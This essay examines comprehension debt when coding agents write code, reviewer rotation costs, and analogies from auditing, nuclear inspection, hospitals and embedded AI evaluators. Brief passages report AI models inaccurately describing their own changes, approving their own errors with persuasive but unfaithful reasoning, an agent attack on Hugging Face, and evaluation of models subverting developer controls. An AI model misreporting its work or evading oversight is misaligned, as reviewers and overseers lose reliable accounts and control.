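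*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates who built mobile apps in teams over eight weeks. Some accepted code they didn't understand and got stuck when they had to change it later. Others got suggestions that didn't suit their project because the AI couldn't see the rest of it, came to rely on AI instead of working through problems, or knew too little to notice its mistakes. Ahmad also found students who asked for explanations or rewrote generated code until they understood it. The diaries show that all of this happens, but not how often, and Ahmad didn't test what the students knew.

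One of these students pointed out that it is hard to fit code from ChatGPT into a project without understanding it. People who copy code from a chat window have to find the right file, match the names and see what breaks. An agent that edits the files itself removes that work too, which is another reason to expect people to learn less with agents than with the chat assistants used in most of the experiments.

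### What counts as comprehension debt

Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, measures this gap in understanding against all the code that exists, while Ahmad counts only what a team needs to know to maintain and change its code. If an agent writes 100,000 lines that nobody will ever need to maintain or change, the debt is very large by Osmani's definition and close to zero by Ahmad's.

Ahmad's version is more useful for estimating review time because it corresponds to K(1 − f) for the changes a team will have to make. It also explains how a team can rely heavily on agents without much debt, as *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues, and how a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot of debt.

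Osmani is mainly concerned about code review. Reading a colleague's pull request used to spread knowledge of the system, and senior engineers could review code faster than junior ones could write it. Now a junior engineer with an agent can produce code faster than a senior one can check it, so people approve changes they don't fully understand. The company records that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied fit this description. The median reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, while the total tripled. If she learned only from the ones she commented on, she learned as much as before, but her share of what was new was about a third of what it had been, so g fell by two thirds.

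### A million lines in eleven days

The rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, shows how far agents' output can exceed what a person can read. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release Claude model to move the project from the programming language Zig to Rust, and discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, up to 64 agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, then spent about 12 more hours fixing roughly 1,600 compilation errors.

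The whole effort took 11 days and added more than a million lines, according to a passage Willison quotes. To read all of it once in that time, someone working eight hours a day would have had to read over 11,000 lines an hour, or about three a second. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one reading would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

Sumner instead monitored the agents, read their output for problems, and relied on a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks of the program's behaviour). Other agents reviewed each commit twice for faults. Anthropic's Claude Code seems to have been running the new version by July, judging by a check that Willison published.

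Much of what Sumner knew about Bun's structure and the reasons behind it still applied after those 11 days. He had started the project in 2021, and he says the Rust code closely matched the Zig original. The tests also worked for either language. Few projects have an existing program to copy and such thorough tests to check the copy against. If agents had written a million lines of new features, the reasons for most of the design would also have been new, and nobody could have caught up by reading.

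### What teams knew before agents

Nobody knew all of a large codebase before agents either. Storey says the theory of a program is usually spread in fragments across many people's minds. Even the experienced maintainers in METR's trial didn't know everything about their own projects. The average developer may never have known the average module well.

But it's enough for a team if somebody knows each part. Suppose ten developers each look after a tenth of a system, with f = 0.9 for their own part and 0.1 for the rest. Their average familiarity is only 0.18, but the developer who looks after billing can review the billing change in 2.6 hours. If agents take over the writing and everyone ends up at 0.4 on every part, the average more than doubles, but the quickest review of that change takes 5.6 hours. A survey of how well developers know the whole codebase wouldn't reveal this loss.

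Teams have also long worked with code whose authors had left. The Italian audits suggest that starting again needn't be disastrous when there are good records. But authors usually leave one at a time, after reviewing colleagues' work, answering questions and explaining their decisions in meetings. When agents write the code, the only person to consult may be the one who asked for it, and that person may not have read it.

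Some of Storey's readers objected that cognitive debt is just poor engineering discipline, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agreed in principle, but she thinks the incentives have changed, because a program can now grow faster than people's understanding of it, so even disciplined teams have to slow down deliberately. Some readers told her they already use AI to make that discipline easier.

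Reviewing and directing agents can also build familiarity, which is the strongest reason for optimism. Microsoft's reviewers soon made more useful comments on files they kept reviewing. In Anthropic's trial, the developers who questioned the assistant learned about as much as those who had no AI. A maintainer who plans the change, reads the diff and asks why the agent avoided the existing module might have a g not far below 0.9. She would also give up some of the time the agent saved her, as the explanation gate's users did, and a target for merged pull requests discourages spending time this way.

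If maintainers lose familiarity, comparing them with outsiders will understate the share of time outsiders spend on context. In the billing example, an outsider takes 8 hours and spends 75% of them on context. A maintainer whose familiarity has dropped to 0.5 takes 5 hours, so the ratio R between their times is only 1.6. The usual estimate of the context share, 1 − 1/R, is then 37.5%. A researcher who repeated METR's comparison on such a project might conclude that newcomers had less to learn, when the maintainers had actually forgotten or never known half of the context.

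## Whether AI explanations and handover notes can stand in for familiarity

Losing familiarity matters less if an AI can explain the project on demand. In the billing example, the reviewer could ask a coding agent where the project handles retries, what depends on that code and why it no longer retries certain cards. If she got correct answers within minutes, she wouldn't need 6 hours to learn the context, and neither would any other outsider. This is probably the best objection to the claim that outsiders spend most of their review time on context.

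### What an AI can look up

An agent that can search the repository should answer the first two questions well. Finding every place that uses a function is mechanical work, and language models are good at summarising what code does. Whether the agent can answer the third question depends on whether anyone wrote the reason down. If an old email mentions the contract with the bank and the agent can read it, it may find the reason in seconds. If nobody recorded the reason, the agent can only guess, and the guess may look just like an answer based on a record.

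*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes real cases of both kinds. Reviewers rejected one agent's pull request by citing the project's policy document, which an AI could have found. Maintainers closed another because the changes, though technically correct, didn't address the bottlenecks that mattered. Recognizing that would require knowing how the program behaves in use. Such disagreements about what to build accounted for only 2.2% of the study's rejections, although projects may also merge some misdirected changes without noticing.

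A reviewer also has to know what to ask. A reviewer with experience on other projects will think of some questions, such as whether the repository already has code that does the same job, and the answer would expose a duplicated retry mechanism. She is much less likely to ask whether the finance team needs failed payments to appear in a log by midnight.

Even if AI saves a lot of time, context might still take up most of the review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the billing reviewer's 6 hours of learning context consist of 4 hours finding and reading code and 2 hours working out unwritten reasons. If an AI cuts the 4 hours to half an hour, the review takes 2.5 hours of context and 2 hours of judging, and context's share falls from 75% to 56%. If the AI also halves the judging time, that share rises to 71%. A drop in the time spent on context therefore doesn't by itself refute the claim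 about its share of the review.

### Understanding unfamiliar code with a chat assistant

In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe*, Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026) asked ten advanced students with some industry experience to complete the user registration feature of a web application. The students were new to the application's 35,000 lines of code, and the work required changes in five files. Half of them could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, now an old model. The others could search the web but not use AI.

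| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Average time on the task, including people who gave up | 100 minutes | 99 minutes |
| Average share of time spent on understanding | 69% | 67% |
| Understanding afterwards (high / medium / low) | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 3 / 1 |

The average times and the counts in the last row come from the published results for each student. The researchers rated the students' understanding from their answers to questions and their sketches of the system.

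More students finished with ChatGPT than without it, but those with ChatGPT spent as much time trying to understand the system and understood it no better. Among students with medium understanding, two of three finished with ChatGPT and none of three finished without it. Ten people are too few to establish any of this, and the fastest student, who finished in 29 minutes, had no AI. If the pattern is real, ChatGPT helps authors more than reviewers. An author can run the program to see whether a suggestion works, but a reviewer often receives a change that already runs and has to decide whether it belongs in the project.

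The recordings also show how much ChatGPT's answers depended on what the students asked. One student described the application wrongly in her prompts, and ChatGPT's suggestions rested on the same mistake. Another pasted in code that ChatGPT misidentified, then spent an hour trying to trace the resulting error. A third left out some of the project's data definitions and got advice to change the wrong one, but checked the code first. Current agents can read the repository themselves, which should prevent many errors of the last two kinds, but they may still build on a user's false assumption.

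In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a Copilot experiment by Qiao and colleagues, ten of the 15 students said the assistant hadn't helped them understand the codebase. One said he had used it to search the code rather than to explain it. This may be a sensible way to use it, since an AI's advantage over an outsider should be largest in search.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested code reading on its own. Twenty students read Java snippets of about 30 to 70 lines, using Google's Gemini for half of the snippets, and were then quizzed without AI. They averaged 3.22 out of 4 on the snippets they had read with AI and 3.23 on the others. About half of the quizzes got full marks, which left little room for AI to raise scores. The study set minimum and maximum reading times, so it can't show whether AI saved time.

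The study did show that the students misjudged their own effort. They pressed a button each time a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated, which happened every few seconds. They responded 11.2% more slowly on the tasks with AI, a sign of greater mental load, but didn't rate those tasks as more demanding. About a quarter described letting the AI's explanations replace reading the code, and one of these said they had "missed a lot of vital information" that the code would have given them. A reviewer who finds an explained change easy to follow may therefore have learned less about it than she thinks.

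### Reviewing with an AI's comments

Familiarity makes people more accurate as well as faster. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants found only 67% of the planted errors in code they had never seen, compared with 88.5% in their own. To replace familiarity, an AI would have to make up for the loss of both accuracy and speed.

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code by hand, starting from a ChatGPT review, or with an ideal review that identified all the important problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what seems to be the same experiment. The AI reviews shifted developers' attention, and they found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. They saved no time and were no more confident in the result. The AI was a 2024 model, so a current one might do better on all these measures.

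Developers' opinions are somewhat more favourable. Four of nine who tried the tool in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) said it saved them time, though two had received reviews with factual errors. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to see an AI's review before starting their own. But their preference depended on how well they knew the codebase, so a tool's popularity among maintainers is weak evidence of its value to outsiders.

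*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests that suggest which errors an AI reviewer misses. Each test used five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. When spotting the bug required business knowledge that wasn't visible in the code, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a different issue about sorting and called the function correct. Models from other developers showed the same range. The tests are too small to give an error rate for real projects, but an AI with the same weakness would catch a miscounted retry in the billing change and could easily miss a breach of the bank's contract.

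An AI without context can also raise false alarms, which an outsider then has to investigate. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) describes an agent that warned about a possible problem with an input. The developer replied that the code four lines above already handled it. An outsider could have found that check quickly, but might have needed much longer if it had been in another file.

### Showing newcomers where experts looked

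A tool can also guide newcomers without explaining anything. In *GazePrinter*, Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of experienced Java programmers reading a small library management system, and used the data from three of them. Their code editor plug-in ranks the ten files these experts looked at most and puts coloured bars beside the code, with stronger colours where the experts paid more attention.

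The researchers analysed the results of 38 novices, half of whom used the tool. Everyone read the library system and then tried to make two small changes, one to the colour of a button. The group with the tool read for an average of 9.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the others, and scored slightly lower on the changes. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups then worked on an online shop without the tool. The group that had used it earlier was 12% faster, but this could also be due to chance.

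The tool did change how people read. They opened files in an order closer to the experts' (p = 0.021), and as a group they looked at 38 files instead of 63. They also rated their understanding of the library system at 5.1 out of 10, compared with 3.9 in the other group, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They seem to have read more like the experts without learning what the experts learned.

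The experts were skilled in Java, but nothing suggests that they had maintained the library system. Their recordings could pass on good reading habits, but not the reasons behind the project's design, so recordings of maintainers might help more. The programs were also only 2,228 and 3,150 lines long. Knowing which ten files to open would help far more in a repository of two million lines.

Having an AI write the guide would take less effort. Kuang and colleagues cite a study by Balfroid and colleagues, who tried this with codebase tours for new developers. The AI's explanations repeated the code comments and lacked context, links and any sense of priority. The eye recordings supply that sense of priority, so the two methods might work better together.

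### What agents write about their own changes

Most agents' pull requests already give reviewers an explanation, in a description of the change that the agent writes. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists. Its pull requests took a median of 0.02 hours to be merged or closed, and projects merged 83% of them. GitHub Copilot wrote long descriptions with many code samples. Its pull requests took a median of 13 hours, and projects merged 43% of them.

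Watanabe and colleagues suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers understand a change faster, but acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could also explain the pattern. Codex's changes were smaller. 0.02 hours is just over a minute, too short for most reviewers to have read the description and judged the code. Among the 7,408 pull requests that drew a comment, the time to the first comment differed only slightly between agents, which only weakly supports the idea that headings save reviewers time.

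Most pull request descriptions written by AI agents at least match the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) used a program to flag descriptions that didn't fit the size of the change, the types of file involved or the kind of task. It flagged 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. In a sample that people checked, the program caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Correcting for both errors would raise the figure to about 2.4%, though the sample wasn't random.

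*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally matched their edits. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents do slightly worse than people at summarising a whole pull request (similarity scores of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people) but slightly better at describing individual commits (0.72 and 0.68).

Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions. Of these, 45% claimed changes the agent hadn't made, and 22% left out significant changes it had made. A reviewer can catch both faults by reading the diff, without knowing the project. But all three studies compare descriptions with the change itself, so they can't detect the omission when a description covers the new retry mechanism accurately but doesn't mention the old one.

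An outsider needs to know why the agent made the change. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) distinguishes a summary of what changed from the developer's intent, or the purpose of the change. It tries to infer the intent from the developer's conversation with the agent, the agent's plans, and linked tasks and requirements. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) also treats intent as hard to recover from code alone, and suggests using emails and discussions between engineers. A good handover note would draw on these materials, and could also list the designs the agent dropped, the existing code it considered reusing, and anything it assumed about the project.

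No study seems to have timed outsiders reviewing the same change with and without a handover note. Knowing what code is for doesn't guarantee understanding it. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners who understood the purpose of AI-generated code still failed to understand the code itself 58% of the time. Professional reviewers would do better, but would also face much longer changes.

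### Errors that the explanation shares with the code

An agent that never found the existing retry module will write a second one and describe it accurately, but the description will leave out the first because the agent doesn't know about it. An outsider who compares the description with the code will find that they agree, but that won't reveal the omission. Asking the agent for its reasons may not help, because *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) warns that a model can make up an account of its reasoning after the fact.

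*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) measured how often models miss their own errors. The models converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then judged whether the new program behaved like the old one. The same line can give different results in the two versions. For example, 7/2 is 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. The models caught about 68% of the changes in behaviour that they had introduced. The model that made the most such errors caught all of them, while another approved every one of its own. Several models correctly explained how the two versions differ and then concluded that the program's behaviour was unchanged. Someone who didn't know Python could easily find that explanation convincing.

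Longer explanations aren't necessarily safer to rely on. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to defend a wrong verdict with persuasive reasons that don't reflect how it reached the verdict.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the findings of separate reviews by the same model overlapped by 52%, so repeating a review can also turn up something new. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so a second top model may be a less independent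 check than it appears.

None of these studies tested whether a reviewer without context can tell a sound summary from one that only sounds plausible. The closest evidence comes from scientists who assessed AI reviews of research papers for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Some were impressed that the AI had read the papers' code, which they thought human reviewers wouldn't do. One used Claude Code to check comments from the AI reviewers, which included a Claude model. That check isn't independent if both miss the same errors. Another scientist thought the AI was right that a paper's code lacked a particular check, but couldn't be sure without reading all of the code.

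Outsiders who review a large amount of agents' work may have to rely on AI. Three outsiders had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts to examine for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". They also mistook an agent's name for a project phase until their third visit.

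An explanation tends to save more time when the reviewer can easily check it. If an AI tells the billing reviewer that a certain file contains the retry logic, she can confirm this within a minute by opening the file. If it tells her that the project has no other retry logic, she has to search two million lines, trust the AI's search or ask someone who knows the system.

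## Keeping one reviewer on a project or rotating reviewers

AI explanations can't yet reliably replace someone who knows the system, so teams have to decide how many people should learn it. One reviewer can stay on a project and learn the context once, or several people can share the reviews and each learn it.

As an invented example, suppose an agent will submit 20 changes to a project. Each reviewer needs K = 10 hours to learn the context and r = 2 hours to judge each change. One standing reviewer would need 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 hours. Four reviewers taking turns would need 4 × 10 + 20 × 2 = 80 hours in total, and using a new reviewer for every change would take 20 × (10 + 2) = 240 hours.

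The 80-hour total holds only if a reviewer still knows the project when she comes back after others have reviewed three changes. To keep up, each of the four reviewers might spend 0.25 hours on every change the others have reviewed since her last turn. Of the 20 turns, 16 are return visits with three changes to catch up on. That adds 16 × 3 × 0.25 = 12 hours, for a total of 92.

| Arrangement | Context hours | Judging hours | Total | Context share |
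|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standing reviewer | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| Four taking turns | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Four taking turns and catching up | 52 | 40 | 92 | 57% |
| A new reviewer each time | 200 | 40 | 240 | 83% |

Reviewers spend a fifth of their time on context in the first row and five sixths in the last, even though the project and the changes are the same in every row. So whether they spend most of their time on context depends partly on how a team assigns its reviews.

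### What changes the ranking

For N changes and m reviewers who take equal turns in a fixed order, with u hours of catching up per missed change, the total number of hours is

H = mK + Nr + (N − m)(m − 1)u

One reviewer always needs the fewest hours under this formula, because each extra person adds learning time and nobody judges faster. But the relative advantage shrinks when changes take longer to judge. If each change takes 20 hours to judge instead of 2, the standing reviewer needs 410 hours and the four who catch up need 452, only 10% more. Rotation therefore adds relatively little time to the review of long agent work, provided that K doesn't grow with r.

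A longer series of changes helps rotation only to a limited extent, because each reviewer learns the project once but has to keep up with the others' reviews for as long as they share the work. With 200 changes of the original size, the standing reviewer again needs 410 hours. Four rotating reviewers need 440 hours if they never catch up on one another's reviews and 587 if they do.

The order of the last two rows reverses if K, the time to learn the whole context, is under 0.75 hours, which is how long it takes to catch up on three changes. A new reviewer each time then needs fewer hours than the four returning reviewers. The four would save time by relearning the whole context on every turn instead of catching up on the changes.

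The standing reviewer can lose her advantage for reasons that the formula leaves out:

- **Workload.** If all 20 changes arrive in one week, she can't finish 50 hours of work in a 40-hour week. The four who catch up need 23 hours each.
- **Departure.** If she leaves halfway through and her successor also needs 10 hours to learn the context, the total is 60, still less than 92. The rotating team comes out ahead only if the successor would need more than 42 hours, perhaps because nobody else knows why the code is the way it is. If there is only a one in four chance that she leaves, the figure rises to 168 hours.
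- **Missed faults.** Rotation takes 42 extra hours. If an undetected fault takes 100 hours to repair, rotation pays for itself by preventing one fault in roughly every 48 changes.

There are two practical reasons to rotate reviewers. A standing reviewer may stop noticing a bad habit in the code or be reluctant to criticise a design she approved earlier, while a newcomer has no earlier approval to defend. And if several people know the billing system, someone will still know the reason for the rule about certain cards after one of them leaves.

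### Evidence from software projects

*Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) found the link between inexpert reviewers and later defects in six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. The paper counted reviewers as lacking expertise in a module if they had done little of its writing and little of its reviewing, with 5% as the usual cut-off.

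The link is a reason to avoid using a new reviewer each time, but not to avoid a small rota. Each of the four reviewers in the example handles a quarter of the changes and would soon count as an expert. With a new reviewer each time, each person's share would fall below 5% once there were more than 20 changes. The result is also a correlation. A module that nobody wants to look after may end up with both unfamiliar reviewers and defects, and keeping one reviewer on it wouldn't necessarily fix the code.

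The same study gives some support to the idea that people can learn a project by reviewing it. Between 67% and 86% of the developers who contributed to a module had written none of its changes but had helped review 21–39% of those changes. If agents do the writing, more of a team's experts will have to be people who have reviewed the code but not written it.

Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020) looked for a compromise in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*. Their program, SofiaWL, suggests reviewers for each change. If each file in the change is known to at least two developers, it picks experts who have few reviews waiting. If any file is known to only one developer, it suggests someone else, who then learns about the file by reviewing it. They tested the program on the histories of large open-source projects by replacing some of the actual reviewers with its suggestions. The number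 of files at risk from departures fell by 28%, reviews were 12% less concentrated on the busiest people, and the average expertise of reviewers rose by 3%.

So a team may be able to spread knowledge without giving up expertise if it rotates reviewers only where one person holds the knowledge. But the simulation assumes that people know a file once they have reviewed it. That assumption is less safe when reviewers approve more of agents' changes without comment, as they did in the company records that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. The simulation also didn't measure how long the substitutes would have needed to learn the context or whether they would have found the same faults.

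### Audit partners

The argument about independence has been tested longest in auditing. The forced changes of audit firm in Italy are the more expensive approach, because first-year audits take longer. Many countries instead require the firm to replace the partner in charge of the audit. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 limits a lead partner to five years in a row with a public company. The firm keeps the client, most of the team and all the papers, so only one person has to start again.

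Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, found signs that long tenure harms audit quality. They studied Australian companies in 1995, before rotation was compulsory there. Partners who had been with a financially distressed client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might not survive. Some evidence also suggested that long-serving partners' clients more often only just reached their profit targets, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. A third measure of quality, based on unusual accounting adjustments, showed no effect.

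Gipper and colleagues, whose American data also covered changes of audit firm, found no general decline in audit quality over a partner's term and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved it. But partners were limited to five years, so the data can't show how longer terms affect quality.

In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used a more direct measure, records of the corrections that Chinese auditors made companies apply to their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a new partner's first year, which fits the idea that a newcomer notices problems the previous partner missed. They were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year, when that partner knew the client best. Presumably departing partners were more careful because a successor would soon read their work. If that's right, a team could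 get some of the benefit of rotation just by telling a standing reviewer that someone else will examine a sample of her approvals.

A software team that adopts the principle shouldn't also adopt the five-year limit. Audit clients pay their auditors, and a partner who upsets a large client may lose the account, so long tenure creates a conflict of interest that most code reviewers don't have. Maintainers face different pressures, such as a target for merged changes, and rotation won't relieve these because a newcomer would face them too.

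### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses standing reviewers but limits their terms. Since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it has expanded its resident inspector programme so that at least two inspectors live near each plant and work there full time. Inspectors can stay at one site for up to seven years before the NRC moves them to protect their objectivity. Specialists from its regional offices also visit to inspect particular subjects, such as radiation protection.

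Seven years is much longer than most software reviews last, which suggests that the NRC puts a high value on knowing one plant well. But seven years hasn't been shown to be the best length, and nobody seems to have compared plants whose inspectors stayed three years with plants whose inspectors stayed seven.

Inspectors who are permanently on site can also miss a slow change. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years while the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and an NRC task force later concluded that it had been preventable. People who regularly see acid deposits may come to regard them as normal, but a single case can't show that familiarity was to blame, and the NRC had also failed to follow up properly on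 warnings from other plants.

A plant also changes far more slowly than a repository in which agents write most of the code. Most of what an inspector learns in her first year is still true in her fifth, whereas a software reviewer's knowledge can go out of date within months. The reviewer has to keep reviewing to stay familiar with the project, so a long assignment is worth less if she spends much of it on other work.

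### Handovers in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the few measurements of what goes wrong when responsibility passes from one person to another. *Does Housestaff Discontinuity of Care Increase the Risk for Preventable Adverse Events?* (Petersen, Brennan and colleagues, 1994) compared patients who had suffered a preventable injury from their treatment with similar patients who hadn't. When the injury happened, 26% of the injured patients had a doctor from another team, compared with 12% of the others. Doctors covering for another team often work at night, with more patients and fewer colleagues, so their unfamiliarity with the patients may not explain all of the difference.

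A better handover can reduce the harm. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) followed 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after they introduced a standard handover. Doctors learned to cover the same points in the same order, including how ill each patient was and what might go wrong. The doctor taking over had to repeat the main points back. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The spoken handover took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the change.

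The study had no comparison hospitals without the programme, but unpreventable injuries didn't decline significantly, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had simply started admitting healthier patients. The programme included training and reminders as well as the new format, so it's unclear which part mattered.

Handovers between code reviewers should be less dangerous than handovers between doctors, because a pull request can wait until the new reviewer has finished reading and a patient often can't. But a reviewer's mistake may take much longer to discover. A doctor who has missed something may find out within hours, when the patient gets worse, while a reviewer who doesn't know about the bank's contract may approve a change and not learn of the mistake for a year. The programme's most useful idea for software is probably the warning about what might go wrong. A warning such as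 "Don't let anyone retry these cards" takes ten seconds to pass on, and the new reviewer won't find it in the diff.

### Mixed arrangements

A team can get some of the benefits of rotation without sharing out all the reviews. These totals use the same invented numbers as before:

| Arrangement for 20 changes | Total hours |
|---|---|
| One standing reviewer | 50 |
| One standing reviewer, then a successor who starts cold | 60 |
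| One standing reviewer, then a successor with an overlap | 60 |
| A standing reviewer, plus the same outsider on every fifth change | 68 |
| A standing reviewer, plus a new outsider on every fifth change | 98 |
| Two standing reviewers who both review every change | 100 |

In the overlapping handover, the successor joins the first reviewer for two changes. That adds 4 hours of judging and, say, an hour of the first reviewer's time for explanations. If it halves the successor's learning from 10 hours to 5, the total matches a cold start. Even then, the overlap is better, because the first reviewer can pass on reasons that nobody wrote down. If the team waits until she has resigned, there may be no time for an overlap.

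Having the same outsider review every fifth change adds only 18 hours, but by the fourth visit the outsider may share the standing reviewer's assumptions. Bringing in a new outsider each time avoids this but adds 48 hours, 40 of them spent learning the project. A team could reserve outside reviews for changes where a fresh opinion matters most, such as a new way of handling payments.

Paired reviews take the most reviewer time of any option in the table, but only they give every change two full readings. The pair can also divide the work. A reviewer who knows the project can check whether the change duplicates an existing module, while one with less context questions the project's usual approach. The pair will do worse if each reviewer assumes the other has read the difficult file.

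### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI now face the same choice with outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Judging how a company trains, tests and uses its models is a much broader job than judging a pull request, but these evaluators also have to learn how the company works first.

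The argument for embedding evaluators is partly about timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such tests couldn't have caught the problems behind July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because those problems arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to have evaluators present throughout development, but it doesn't settle whether they should be the same people the whole time.

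Anthropic has gone further towards standing reviewers. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. In the review formula, that means raising f. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's findings.

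Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a limit on how long the same six people can stay, so the arrangement may also lack an equivalent of the NRC's seven-year limit.

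Secrecy makes rotation harder than it is on a software team. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. If one of the six embedded evaluators leaves, a replacement from METR may therefore have a lot to learn. Teams usually reduce this problem by spreading knowledge among colleagues, but these evaluators can do so only within their own team. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. This would protect trade secrets but stop evaluators from comparing two companies' practices at first hand.

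New evaluators have less freedom to report their findings, as well as less context. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluator firms' reports while they learn how its models operate. There is a reasonable case for this because newcomers do make mistakes, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI, but a company can help them correct facts without having approval over their conclusions. If Anthropic replaced METR with a new firm every few years on these terms, each new firm would at first need Anthropic's approval for its reports.

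Money is a separate threat to independence, and rotation reduces it only a little. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to keep the client happy, much as an audit partner does. Replacing the individual evaluators wouldn't remove that reason, because the firm would still want the contract.

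More than 100 signatories to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked for each company to have several evaluation organisations that have no other significant business with it and are free to explain where their conclusions differ. This would be like the paired review in the table, but on a much larger scale. Several standing teams would give a company independent opinions without anyone having to leave, although each team would have to learn the company's systems separately.

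OpenAI's arrangements are closer to a series of visits. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. If each member needs a month to learn how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, that will take a quarter of the term. If they need three months, only one is left for the assessment. These figures are assumptions. Apollo should need less time to learn because it has worked with OpenAI before and will examine four specific questions, such as whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls.

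METR's first assessment at OpenAI is similarly limited to the company's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. OpenAI calls them a first phase and plans further embedded work in the longer term, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If OpenAI hires new teams for the second phase, they will have to redo most of the work of learning the project.

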